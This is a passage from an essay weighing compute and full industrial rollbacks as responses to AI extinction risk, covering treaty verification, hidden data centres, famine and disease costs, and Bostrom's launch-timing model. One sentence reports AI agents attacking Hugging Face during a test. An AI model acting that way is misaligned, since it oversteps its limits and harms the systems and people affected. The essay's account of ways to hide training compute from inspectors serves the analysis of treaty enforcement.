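The two studies are compatible, because inventing an idea can take far less compute than proving its value. Someone with eight chips could have invented the transformer but would have had trouble discovering how much better it was than its rivals at scale. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is also inconclusive. In one of its models, more research effort can easily make up for a shortage of compute, but in another, which accounts for the growing size of the most important experiments, it hardly can. Progress would therefore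 probably slow after a compute rollback, but there is little reason to expect it to stop. Barnett concludes that limits on compute would have to be combined with other measures, such as laws. A rollback might therefore need a research ban like the one in the draft treaty.

Published model files would also help anyone who carried on developing AI. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that running a model takes much less hardware than training one. A secret project could use an existing model to do some of its research. It could also train a new model on the existing one's answers, a method called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities using 3 per cent of the training compute. Distillation alone may not produce anything better than the original, but it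 would spare a secret project much of the work of catching up.

### Finding hidden sites

The cooling and power that reveal a large data centre are much harder to notice at a small one. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site in its test above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller sites. The cooling units at a site with 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container, so the 410 chips in the example would fit in five.

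The limit of 10,000 chips comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the analysis assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, though they think sites near the upper end would be difficult to hide.

The owner of a concealed site would still have to power it. According to Yudkowsky and Soares's website, a data centre inside a mountain that ran on diesel generators would need about one tanker of fuel a day for 10,000 chips, and 20 a day for 200,000, which somebody would notice. A nuclear reactor would need no such deliveries. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much. Spies and whistleblowers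 might be more useful than satellites for finding a site powered by a reactor.

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examine whether a country could hide 100,000 H100s on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, but hardware failures would require either a great deal of spare equipment or very difficult maintenance. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Satellites could also watch the shipyards and cable-laying vessels during construction. Teague and colleagues conclude that a country trying to cheat would be more likely to build underground or inside an ordinary-looking factory.

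A compute rollback would be easier to enforce in some ways than a treaty that lets companies keep their chips. Inspectors who found a cluster of AI chips wouldn't have to work out what it was doing, because the chips would be illegal. Secret projects would also struggle to replace broken parts without a legal market. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspectors would have trouble with well-hidden sites and with training spread across many small ones, and better algorithms would make both more useful.

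Secret chip factories are a more distant worry. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could build one for the most advanced chips today. A secret factory would become feasible if simpler chips were enough, but it would still be easier to find than the data centre it supplied. A compute rollback could therefore prevent the largest training runs for years, and perhaps for decades if research slowed sharply. It would not be permanent unless inspections continued, and inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites.

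### Three technologies that people gave up

The most successful precedent is the Montreal Protocol, the agreement to protect the ozone layer. Every UN member state has joined, and together they have eliminated about 99 per cent of the chemicals it controls. Manufacturers had substitutes for refrigerators and foam. Richer countries helped poorer ones pay to switch, and members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out.

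In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical banned under the Montreal Protocol, had been rising since about 2012. They later used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. The agreement survived because the chemical escaped into the air, where other countries could measure it. Forbidden AI training would be harder to detect this way, because it gives off only heat, as permitted computing does.

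Chemical weapons are closer to AI because governments valued them for fighting rivals. Under a convention that took effect in 1997, eight countries declared stockpiles totalling about 72,000 tonnes. International inspectors watched the destruction of these stockpiles, and the United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. Armies could use explosives and, in some cases, nuclear weapons instead, and gas was of limited use against soldiers with masks.

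Chemical weapons inspectors could see only what governments showed them. Syria declared a stockpile in 2013, but international investigators found that its forces used sarin again in 2017. Small groups could also make chemical weapons without a government's help. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo produced sarin and released it on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. The ban on chemical weapons has lasted because a few violations don't give anyone control of the world, and other governments can punish the offender afterwards. If a single hidden superintelligence could kill everyone, a rollback with a similar record would not be good enough.

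Firearms in Japan are the most famous case and the most doubtful. Portuguese traders introduced them in 1543, and Japanese armies soon used them in large numbers. Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that Japan later chose to return to the sword. In his account, the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, brought gunmaking under central control and gradually ordered fewer guns, partly because the warrior class disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a swordsman.

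Historians of Japan dispute this. David Howell shows in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) that guns remained common in the countryside, where farmers used them to protect crops from animals. The authorities licensed and counted the guns but did not try to abolish them. On this view, guns became less important in war mainly because Japan had hardly any war for two centuries. Swords and bows could replace them only because no enemy with better weapons was attacking. Officials could check registered guns in the villages, but they also found some unregistered ones.

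Whichever account is right, foreign pressure ended the arrangement. American warships arrived in 1853 to demand that Japan open its ports, and Japanese governments hurried to buy and make modern weapons. Until then, Tokugawa Japan could neglect military technology because it was united and foreign powers had left it alone.

An AI rollback would have few of the advantages that helped in these cases. Existing software and human workers could replace some of what advanced AI does, but a government that expects AI to give it military dominance won't regard them as substitutes. Large data centres are at least as visible as a declared stockpile of poison gas, so a compute rollback would at first resemble chemical disarmament, but it would become more like the search for undeclared weapons as the equipment needed for advanced AI shrank.

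### Whether industry would return

A full rollback would almost eliminate the problem of hidden chips, because a chip is useless without electricity and hard to maintain without spare parts. But people would have strong reasons to rebuild industry, and the rollback would also have to prevent them from doing so.

Research on recovery after a collapse suggests that people could probably rebuild industry after a rollback. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill thinks that civilisation would very likely recover even from a catastrophe that killed most people. His examples include the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third to a half of Europeans without causing a lasting loss of technology, and Hiroshima, which had regained its pre-war population by the late 1950s. Neither is a close match for a full rollback, because medieval Europe kept its tools and institutions,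 and the rest of Japan helped to rebuild Hiroshima. People in both places were also free to rebuild, whereas those enforcing a rollback would try to stop them.

Written knowledge would make a second industrialisation faster than the first. People would know that engines, vaccines and electricity were possible, and a single surviving textbook could spare them generations of trial and error. The most advanced knowledge would help less, because much of it is on computers that would no longer work, and chip-making depends on skills that engineers learn from one another. Even broken machines could serve as models. Cities would also contain enormous amounts of steel, copper and aluminium that people could reuse without mining ore.

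Fuel would be a greater obstacle. People have already used much of the most accessible coal and oil, and the remaining oil often lies under deep water or in rock that only modern equipment can exploit. MacAskill worries that burning more of the accessible coal would make recovery harder, though large deposits near the surface remain in some countries. Lewis Dartnell's essay *Out of the Ashes* (2015) considers whether a society rebuilding its technology could industrialise without fossil fuels. Water could power machinery, as it did in the first cotton mills, and charcoal could replace coal in making iron, as it still does in parts of Brazil. But growing enough wood would take a lot of land. Dartnell concluded that an industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult but didn't rule it out.

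It is unclear from history how long the world would take to industrialise again after a rollback. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, but industrialisation began only once, in Britain, and then spread. It may require unusual luck, or it may have spread before other countries had time to industrialise independently.

A full rollback would fail if even one society industrialised again. Suppose, for illustration, that the world contained 200 independent societies and that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting to industrialise in any year. There would be about a 2 per cent chance that at least one would start in a given year, and about a 14 per cent chance that none would start within a century. The first to succeed could defeat or outgrow its neighbours, which is the advantage to defectors that Moen described. Its neighbours would then have to industrialise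 too or submit.

Someone would have to stop the first society that began to rebuild its industry. To notice a new steelworks on another continent, the enforcers would need satellites, aircraft or at least ships and a network of informants. They would also need fast transport to reach it and weapons good enough to defeat people who might already be making guns. All of this takes steel, fuel, electronics and factories. If one country or organisation kept these to enforce the rollback, the rollback wouldn't be complete, and everyone else would have to trust the only remaining industrial power not to conquer them or build AI itself. If the enforcers gave up their factories as well, they couldn't stop anyone else from building new ones.

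## What a rollback would cost in lives and living standards

A full rollback would eliminate the industries that grow and deliver most of the world's food. A compute rollback would leave those industries in place, so it would do far less harm, and the harm would be mostly economic. Judging the fifth premise of the case for rollback requires at least a rough idea of how much harm each would do.

### Food without industry

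Crops need nitrogen, but most plants can't use the nitrogen gas that makes up most of the air. In the Haber–Bosch process, developed in the early twentieth century, factories combine nitrogen from the air with hydrogen to make ammonia, the basis of synthetic fertiliser. The hydrogen comes from large quantities of natural gas or, in China, coal, according to the World Economic Forum (2023). Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy cites an estimate that making ammonia accounts for roughly 2 per cent of the world's final energy consumption. Farmers also need phosphorus and potassium, which come from mines.

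About half of humanity depends on synthetic nitrogen fertilizer for food. Our World in Data's *World population fed by synthetic nitrogen fertilizers* (2026) puts the share at 48 per cent. That number is less precise than it looks, because the estimate comes from a graph published in 2008 and assumes that the share hasn't changed since. A separate study estimated 3.8 billion people for 2019, also about half. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) gives a range of 40 to 50 per cent and explains that nobody can be more exact because better seeds, irrigation and machinery also raised harvests over the same period, and because rich countries use much of their grain for meat and fuel, so they could lose some of it without going hungry.

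Older sources of nitrogen could replace only part of the loss. Beans and peas take nitrogen from the air, but in late nineteenth-century western Europe they typically yielded less than half as much as cereals. Manure mostly returns nitrogen that crops have already taken from the soil, and farmers have so much manure today partly because synthetic fertiliser helps to grow the animals' feed. Carnegie Science's *Green fertilizers could revolutionize agriculture and increase food security* describes a modern alternative, in which farms make their own fertiliser with renewable energy. This would be small-scale, but somebody would still have to manufacture the equipment.

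Farms would lose more than fertiliser. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) estimated what would happen to yields of wheat, maize, rice and soybeans if a disaster destroyed electrical infrastructure worldwide. These four crops supply 57 per cent of the calories people eat. The researchers divided the world's farmland into small squares and used a statistical model to relate each square's yield to its climate, soil, nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery. They then reduced the industrial inputs and recalculated the yields.

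In the first year, farmers would still have enough diesel for their tractors, but only about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticides, and no electric pumps for irrigation. From the second year they would have no fuel, synthetic fertiliser or pesticides. Cattle would pull the ploughs and provide the only manure.

| Crop | Fall in yield in the first year | Fall in yield once stocks run out |
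|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |

Yields would fall most where farming is most industrial. North America and Oceania would eventually lose almost half their production of these crops. Parts of central Europe would lose up to three quarters, while Africa would lose about a quarter.

The true losses would probably be larger. The model compares places that use tractors and fertiliser with places that don't, but farmers who have always managed without them already have suitable tools, animals and seed. An American maize farmer has none of these, and usually buys new hybrid seed every year. Moersdorf and colleagues had to leave out seeds and farmers' skills for lack of data, and they say that most of the missing factors would increase the losses. The model also produces some odd results, such as higher rice yields without pesticides.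 An earlier study, based on pre-industrial yields, estimated a loss of 60 per cent.

### How many people farms could feed

These results allow a rough estimate of how many people farms could keep alive. The estimate starts from a population of 8 billion and assumes that all food production falls as much as production of the four crops, that farmers can still work the same land by hand and with animals, and that everyone gets an equal share of the food.

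Emily Cassidy and colleagues estimated in *Redefining Agricultural Yields* (2013) that people would have up to 70 per cent more calories if they ate the crops that now go to animals and biofuel. The last row of the table is also based on a guess that a third of this food would be lost because it rots, feeds working animals or can't reach anyone in time.

| Assumption | Harvests fall by 35% | Harvests fall by 48% | Harvests fall by 60% |
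|---|---|---|---|
| People eat and waste food as they do now | 5.2 billion | 4.2 billion | 3.2 billion |
| People eat all the crops themselves | Everyone | 7.1 billion | 5.4 billion |
| People eat all the crops, but a third of the food is lost | 5.9 billion | 4.7 billion | 3.6 billion |

The middle row shows that even a very large fall in harvests need not cause mass starvation if people can move and share the food. A full rollback would make moving it extremely difficult, because more than half the world's people live in towns and cities, many far from the fields that feed them, and they would depend on carts, barges and sailing ships. Moersdorf and colleagues assumed that some transport would continue.

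The other two rows suggest that between 3 and 6 billion people could eat, leaving 2 to 5 billion who couldn't. Assuming equal sharing is also optimistic. Governments tend to ban food exports when they fear shortages, and hungry people may eat the grain they need for seed. The world's food reserves would last only four to seven months, so after a sudden rollback most of the deaths would come within a few years.

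### Disease

People who had enough to eat would still face diseases that industry now controls. City water supplies need electric pumps, and the chlorine that disinfects the water is made by passing an electric current through brine. Vaccines need sterile factories and, in most cases, refrigeration. The World Health Organization estimated in 2024 that vaccination had saved 154 million lives over the previous 50 years, or about 3 million a year.

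Antibiotics would run out too. In 1941, before penicillin was widely available, doctors in Boston reported that 82 per cent of their patients with the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* in their blood had died. Childbirth and surgery would become much more dangerous. Around 9 million people have type 1 diabetes, and most would die soon after insulin ran out.

The largest losses would be among children. In 1800 roughly 40 per cent of children died before age five, compared with about 4 per cent now. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, a return to the old death rate would kill about 47 million more young children annually.

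That is close to a worst case, because people would keep some of what they have learned. They would know that germs cause disease and that boiling water kills them, and they could treat severe diarrhoea with clean water, sugar and salt. Smallpox, a major cause of death in 1800, no longer exists outside laboratories. Death rates might settle between the old level and today's, but they would stay high for as long as the rollback lasted.

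### The plan to deindustrialise Germany

In 1944 the American government considered removing much of Germany's industry. Henry Morgenthau, the Treasury Secretary, wanted to make sure that Germany could never start another war. A Treasury memorandum, reprinted in Teaching American History's *Documents on Plans for Postwar Germany* (1944), proposed dividing the country, destroying its arms industry and the industries supporting it, and giving factories in the Ruhr, its industrial heartland, to countries Germany had devastated. At a meeting on 5 September, some officials wanted to turn the Ruhr and the Saar entirely into farmland.

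Secretary of War Henry Stimson objected in a letter to President Roosevelt that day. He wrote that since 1870, trade based on the region's industry had allowed Germany to support about 30 million more people than its soil alone ever had.

The Allies never carried out the plan in full, but some of its ideas survived. A 1945 memorandum in the State Department's files called it "absolutely essential" to deprive Germany of its chemical, metallurgical and electrical industries. In 1946 the Allies agreed to limit German steel production to 5.8 million tons a year, down from 19 million in 1936.

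Former president Herbert Hoover inspected Germany for President Truman early in 1947, and the Office of Military Government for Germany's *Military government weekly information bulletin* (1947) printed his report in full. Hoover called the idea that Germany could become a "Pastoral State" an illusion, and said it could not be done "unless we exterminate or move 25,000,000 people". The figure was his estimate of how many more people Germany would have than it could support, just over a third of the population of about 71 million he expected by 1949. It is sometimes repeated as a forecast that 25 million Germans would starve, but Hoover allowed for the possibility of moving them.

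Hoover didn't show how he reached the figure of 25 million, but it fits his estimates of food production. German farms had met 85 per cent of the country's needs in 1936, and he calculated that the loss of farmland in the east had reduced this to about 64 per cent. Sixty-four per cent of 71 million is about 45 million people, which leaves 26 million. He also said that removing 25 million people would bring Germany roughly to France's population density, but Germany would still have had about 130 people per square kilometre, compared with about 75 in France.

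Limits on industry would have made the shortage worse. Germany could still make about 700,000 tons of nitrogen a year, but the Allied plan would eventually have reduced this to less than 200,000. Part of the reduction was an accidental result of the limit on steel, since steelmaking produced fertiliser as a by-product. Hoover expected farms to meet less than 60 per cent of the country's needs unless Germany imported large amounts of fertiliser. Szymczak (1947), an American economic official, reported that farms in the American and British zones were producing only about 1,000 calories a day for each person who didn't live on a self-sufficient farm.

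Hoover was arguing for a change of policy, because feeding the two zones was costing American and British taxpayers nearly $600 million a year. War damage and the arrival of millions of expelled Germans also made conditions unusually bad. Even so, Germany was better placed than the world would be after a full rollback, because it still had railways and some fertiliser, and other countries could send food. If every country gave up industry at once, none would have much food to spare or the means to send it far.

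### A rollback over several generations

A slow rollback could prevent most of the starvation by letting the population shrink before food production did. Suppose farms without industry could feed 4 billion people. If women had 1.5 children on average, compared with the 2.1 needed to keep numbers steady, each generation would be about 71 per cent as large as the one before. With 30 years between generations, the population would eventually halve about every 60 years. The decline would begin slowly, because many people alive today have not yet had children, so reaching 4 billion would probably take most of a century.

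Many countries already have birth rates this low without forcing anyone to have fewer children, but most of them have cities, schools and reliable contraception, which a rollback would gradually remove. In 2024, the United Nations projected that the world's population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Much of the reduction would therefore have to come from poorer countries where families are still large, and governments might resort to coercion, as China did with its one-child policy.

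Farming would have to change at the same time. About a quarter of the world's workers are in agriculture, whereas pre-industrial societies needed most of their people to produce food. A shrinking population would also age, leaving fewer young adults to do the extra work. Finding enough working animals would be easier, since the world already has more than 1.4 billion cattle. Moersdorf and colleagues allow one working animal for every 5 hectares, or about 300 million for the world's 1.5 billion hectares of cropland. But breeders would need decades to adapt crops and animals to this kind of farming, and millions of people would have to learn it.

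Even a gradual rollback would increase deaths from disease as medicine disappeared. It would also leave most industry in place for several decades, along with the danger from AI that its supporters want to remove. They would need a moratorium or a compute rollback to protect people in the meantime. If that protection worked for a century, it would be hard to argue that the rest of industry had to be rolled back too.

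### What people would lose with the chips

Fertiliser plants, water pumps and vaccine factories don't need advanced AI chips, so a compute rollback shouldn't cause famine or epidemics. Krueger believes consumers would mainly lose AI itself. This is roughly true for people who mostly use phones and laptops, as long as factories can keep making ordinary processors.

Scientists and governments would lose more. El Capitan, a supercomputer the American government uses to simulate nuclear weapons instead of testing them, contains more than 44,000 chips closely related to those sold for AI. Researchers use similar machines to model the climate, new materials and drugs. They could go back to ordinary processors, but many calculations would take longer and use more electricity.

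Some of AI's most useful applications might survive. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequence, won its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Google DeepMind trained the version that made it famous in about 11 days, on 2018 chips that together were about as fast as eight H100s. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would allow twice that much computing power outside monitored buildings. Scientists would also keep the more than 200 million protein structures AlphaFold has already predicted.

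In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, screening with AI found 29 per cent more breast cancers than ordinary screening and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. Programs that read scans need far less computing than a leading chatbot, so hospitals could probably keep them if the rules allowed modest hardware. Weather forecasters have begun to use AI but still run older models based on physics.

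People would lose the large general-purpose models and whatever help these give programmers, office workers, students and researchers. They would also lose future medical discoveries that need large amounts of computing, and nobody knows how many lives those would save.

The financial losses would be enormous. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced chips. At $30,000 each, about the price of an H100, replacing them would cost about $600 billion. This is only a rough guide to what a government buyback might cost, because many of the chips are cheaper models and the figure leaves out buildings, factories and any bonus for owners who cooperate. Investors valued Nvidia alone at more than $4 trillion at the start of 2026. Most of that value would disappear, and some of the loss would fall on the pension funds of people who had never knowingly invested in AI. Taiwan and South Korea would suffer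 most, because chips are their largest export.

A fall in share prices can cause a recession, though it doesn't destroy food, houses or skills. When the internet boom ended in 2000, American technology shares lost more than three quarters of their value, but the recession that followed was mild. The AI boom may matter more to the wider economy than the internet boom did. The economist Jason Furman calculated that without investment in computing equipment and software, the American economy would hardly have grown in the first half of 2025. He added that other industries would have made up part of the difference, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower. A compute rollback would likewise free electricity, engineers and memory chips for other uses.

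A rollback would do much more harm if governments cast the "broader net" that Krueger says might be necessary. In 2021 a shortage of mostly older, simpler chips prevented carmakers from building about 10 million vehicles. Hospital equipment, power grids and telephone networks also need such chips. Closing the quartz mines at Spruce Pine would do even more harm, because solar panel makers use the same quartz as chipmakers.

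## Whether the stakes justify the losses and the means

The fifth premise of the case for rollback is that human extinction would be worse than anything people would suffer by losing the industry. But the suffering would be certain, while extinction might never happen and rollback might not prevent it. Whether rollback is worthwhile depends on how likely extinction is, how much each policy lowers that chance, and whether only people alive today count.

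### Three policies compared

Let p be the chance that AI kills everyone within the lifetimes of people now alive if development continues alongside safety work. Suppose that a full rollback kills 3 billion people, which is within the range suggested by the estimates of food production. Suppose also that it leaves a tenth of the extinction risk, because somebody might keep their chips or rebuild industry. Finally, suppose that a compute rollback leaves half the risk, because of hidden chips and better algorithms, and that it causes no famine but 100 million people die because medical advances never happen.

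This illustrative calculation assumes a population of 8 billion and a probability p that AI causes extinction if development continues. Expected deaths, in billions, are then 8p. If a compute rollback kills 0.1 billion people and halves the risk of extinction, expected deaths are 0.1 + 0.5p × 7.9. If a full rollback kills 3 billion and cuts the risk to a tenth, they are 3 + 0.1p × 5.

| Chance of extinction if development continues | Expected deaths if it continues | After a compute rollback | After a full rollback |
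|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 billion | 0.14 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 10% | 0.8 billion | 0.5 billion | 3.1 billion |
| 50% | 4.0 billion | 2.1 billion | 3.3 billion |
| 90% | 7.2 billion | 3.7 billion | 3.5 billion |

Continued development is the best choice if p, the probability that it leads to human extinction, is below about 2.5 per cent. A full rollback is better than continuing if p is above 40 per cent, but p must be above 84 per cent for it to be better than a compute rollback, which removes only the chips. If removing the chips eliminated three quarters of the risk instead of the assumed half, a full rollback would never be the best choice. A supporter of full rollback therefore has to believe both that AI will almost certainly kill everyone and that removing the chips would do little to stop it.

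The case for a compute rollback also depends on how much risk it removes. If it removed only a twentieth, continuing would be better unless p was above about 20 per cent. A moratorium that lowered the risk as much as a compute rollback but let hospitals and scientists keep their machines would be better than either.

The table includes only people alive now. For them, postponing extinction by a century would be as good as preventing it, because almost all of them would be dead by then. A temporary rollback could therefore protect them.

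Counting future people changes the result. Suppose that extinction would also prevent the births of 100 billion people. If p is 10 per cent, the expected loss is 10.8 billion lives if development continues, 5.5 billion after a compute rollback and 4.1 billion after a full rollback. The full rollback is then the best choice, provided that it lasts and that a world without industry would have as many people in it. If that world had only half as many, and the missing people counted as a loss, the expected loss from a full rollback would be about 54 billion lives, making it by far the worst choice.

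### Bostrom's model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped make extinction by AI a serious subject, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he argues that people alive today could have good reason to accept a high risk of it. Yampolskiy and Hunt had compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom instead compares it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from ageing and disease, and he thinks a superintelligence that worked as intended could cure both.

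He adopts a person-affecting perspective, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves the impersonal perspective, which also considers people who might be born later, for future work.

His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching increases life expectancy if

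(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true if x is below about 97 per cent.

Nearly all of that tolerance for risk comes from the promise of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to a remaining 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would be 67 per cent. Someone who agrees with Yampolskiy that the risk is above 99 per cent should refuse to launch even for 1,400 years.

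The 97 per cent figure also ignores the possibility of waiting until superintelligence is safer. Bostrom's next model includes it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Let p₀ be the risk of extinction from launching today and r the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The delay that gives people the longest life expectancy is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

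If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch immediately. The table applies the formula to several cases.

| Risk from launching today | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |

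When safety improves very quickly, a short wait is enough. When it improves very slowly, people usually gain little by waiting and may die before the launch. The longest delays are best when safety improves at a moderate rate or the initial risk is extreme. With a 95 per cent risk and no safety progress, launching at once would be best. Results like this have upset Bostrom's critics.

Bostrom then changes the assumptions one at a time. It usually makes sense to wait longer if people care less about the distant future, because centuries of extra life are then worth less to them, or if each extra year matters less than the one before. It makes sense to wait less if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. Giving priority to the worst-off also shortens the wait, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch.

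Bostrom also thinks safety work will progress unevenly. Before a superintelligence exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have a system ready to launch, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. He therefore expects very fast progress for perhaps a few weeks or months, then fairly fast progress for around a year before it slows. If so, the best plan is often to pause for a few months or years just before full deployment, advice he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, developers should base the launch date on the results instead of fixing it in advance.

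This is nearly the opposite of a compute rollback, which would dismantle the equipment before researchers had the system he thinks they could learn most from. But his plan requires people to stop at the right moment. He prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead on extra precautions, and he admits that the lead is currently only months long. The plan also assumes that a system ready to launch isn't yet dangerous. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a superintelligence might do harm before its makers deploy it.

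### Objections to the model

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who calls Bostrom one of the biggest influences on his views about AI, was appalled by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom counts only existing people, although his earlier work emphasised the enormous number who might live in the future. Häggström cares about those future people, and the model gives his concern no weight. Bostrom acknowledges this limit and says his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy. This doesn't satisfy Häggström, who thinks a researcher is responsible for which calculation he chooses to publish first.

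Bostrom does consider people who care about others now alive. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but the grandchildren might want an earlier one for hers, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. That doesn't answer Häggström, because people born in 2300 can't wish now for an earlier launch for our sake, so nothing offsets our concern for them.

Häggström also doubts that most people would accept anything like the risks in the model. He expects they would find it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. The formula can account for such views. Someone who considers 1,400 more years only twice as good as 40 should accept a risk of at most 50 per cent, and someone who considers them only a tenth better should accept at most about 9 per cent.

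Bostrom replies to a similar view, that a life of about 70 years is already full and more years add little. He accepts that the view would justify much longer delays, but suspects that people hold it because old age today brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but not that they would risk everyone else's lives to extend their own.

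Häggström's most important objection is about consent. A patient chooses whether to have surgery, but a company that launched a superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent, though he doesn't insist on unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom doesn't mention consent. The same requirement would rule out a full rollback imposed by force, since few people would vote for a policy that might starve them.

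People may also be able to live much longer without superintelligence. Bostrom says that if they became confident that deaths from ageing would soon fall by 90 per cent without it, they could wait 50 years for a safer launch with a smaller risk of dying in that time than they now face over 10 years. He considers this more plausible if superintelligence is several decades away. Some medical AI needs little computing power, so a compute rollback would slow some of the research into such treatments but not necessarily end it.

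A full rollback is much harder to defend from the same perspective. It would kill people and deprive the survivors of modern medicine. If this cut average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 20, then under Bostrom's simplest model, launching a superintelligence would be better than a full rollback unless the risk of extinction was above 98.6 per cent.

### Whether a lasting rollback would itself be a catastrophe

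Concern for future generations doesn't clearly support a rollback. Extinction would prevent all of them from existing, but the philosophers who have done most to draw attention to that loss don't think survival is enough. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end intelligent life from Earth prematurely, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable development. The definition covers permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never develops the technology it could have had, for example because civilisation collapses and never recovers.

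The philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020) as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and he counted a permanent collapse of civilisation as one. He was thinking of what people could achieve over millions of years, such as ending disease and poverty or settling other planets. A small farming population could do none of this, and it could not deflect an asteroid.

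On these definitions, a permanent full rollback would probably be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody starved. One that ended after a few centuries would not be, as long as people recovered. But the danger from AI would return with industry, so supporters of a rollback could prevent it permanently only by giving up most of what Bostrom and Ord wanted to protect.

A compute rollback is easier to reconcile with their view, because people could reverse it once they knew how to build AI safely. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even a very long delay could be worthwhile from the impersonal perspective if it made extinction less likely. In his 2026 paper he worries that a temporary halt might become permanent, especially if a strict worldwide agreement left nowhere for AI development to continue or if campaigners made the idea of superintelligence shameful. He notes that Yudkowsky and Soares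 propose a treaty with no end date, although they seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually.

Someone who values survival more than growth can reject the definitions. The fact that humanity could settle the galaxy doesn't mean that it has a duty to, or that people who live well on Earth have suffered a catastrophe. If people never exist, nobody misses out. Some people also believe that life in small communities, with more physical work and fewer machines, is better than life in a modern city. If they are right, a rollback might fulfil humanity's potential instead of destroying it.

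This reply is partly persuasive. Calling both extinction and stagnation existential catastrophes doesn't make them equally bad, because survivors or their descendants can change their minds. A full rollback could therefore prevent human extinction, which is all its supporters claim it would do, and still be an existential catastrophe as Bostrom and Ord define the term.

But even if a simple life is better, billions would die before anyone could live it, and children would die of diseases that vaccines now prevent. People who prefer such a life can try to live it without taking industry away from everyone else. They need the argument from extinction to justify imposing it, so they still have to show that a less destructive policy would not prevent extinction.

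### From high stakes to violence

Reasoning about enormous stakes can justify almost anything if people apply it mechanically. In the same 2013 paper, Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. In his book *Here Be Dragons* (2016), Häggström imagined the CIA director telling the American president about a lunatic somewhere in Germany who has a one in a million chance of destroying humanity. By Bostrom's calculation, removing that danger would be worth at least 10 billion lives, more than 100 times the population of Germany. A president who took this literally might decide to kill everyone in the country. Bostrom did not propose this, but Häggström wrote that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians using the calculation to guide policy.

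A private person could apply similar reasoning to the people who build AI. The argument would need four premises.

1. AI will almost certainly kill everyone if nobody stops its developers.
2. Attacking those developers would make extinction substantially less likely.
3. No peaceful method would work as well.
4. The victims have no rights that forbid the attack, or the stakes override those rights.

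Nobody knows that the first premise is true. Many experts think the risk is serious, but estimates vary widely, and the most pessimistic arguments depend on disputed claims about how future systems will behave. Someone considering murder also has a particular reason to distrust their own certainty, because people have killed for many causes they were sure would save the world, and most of them were wrong about the facts.

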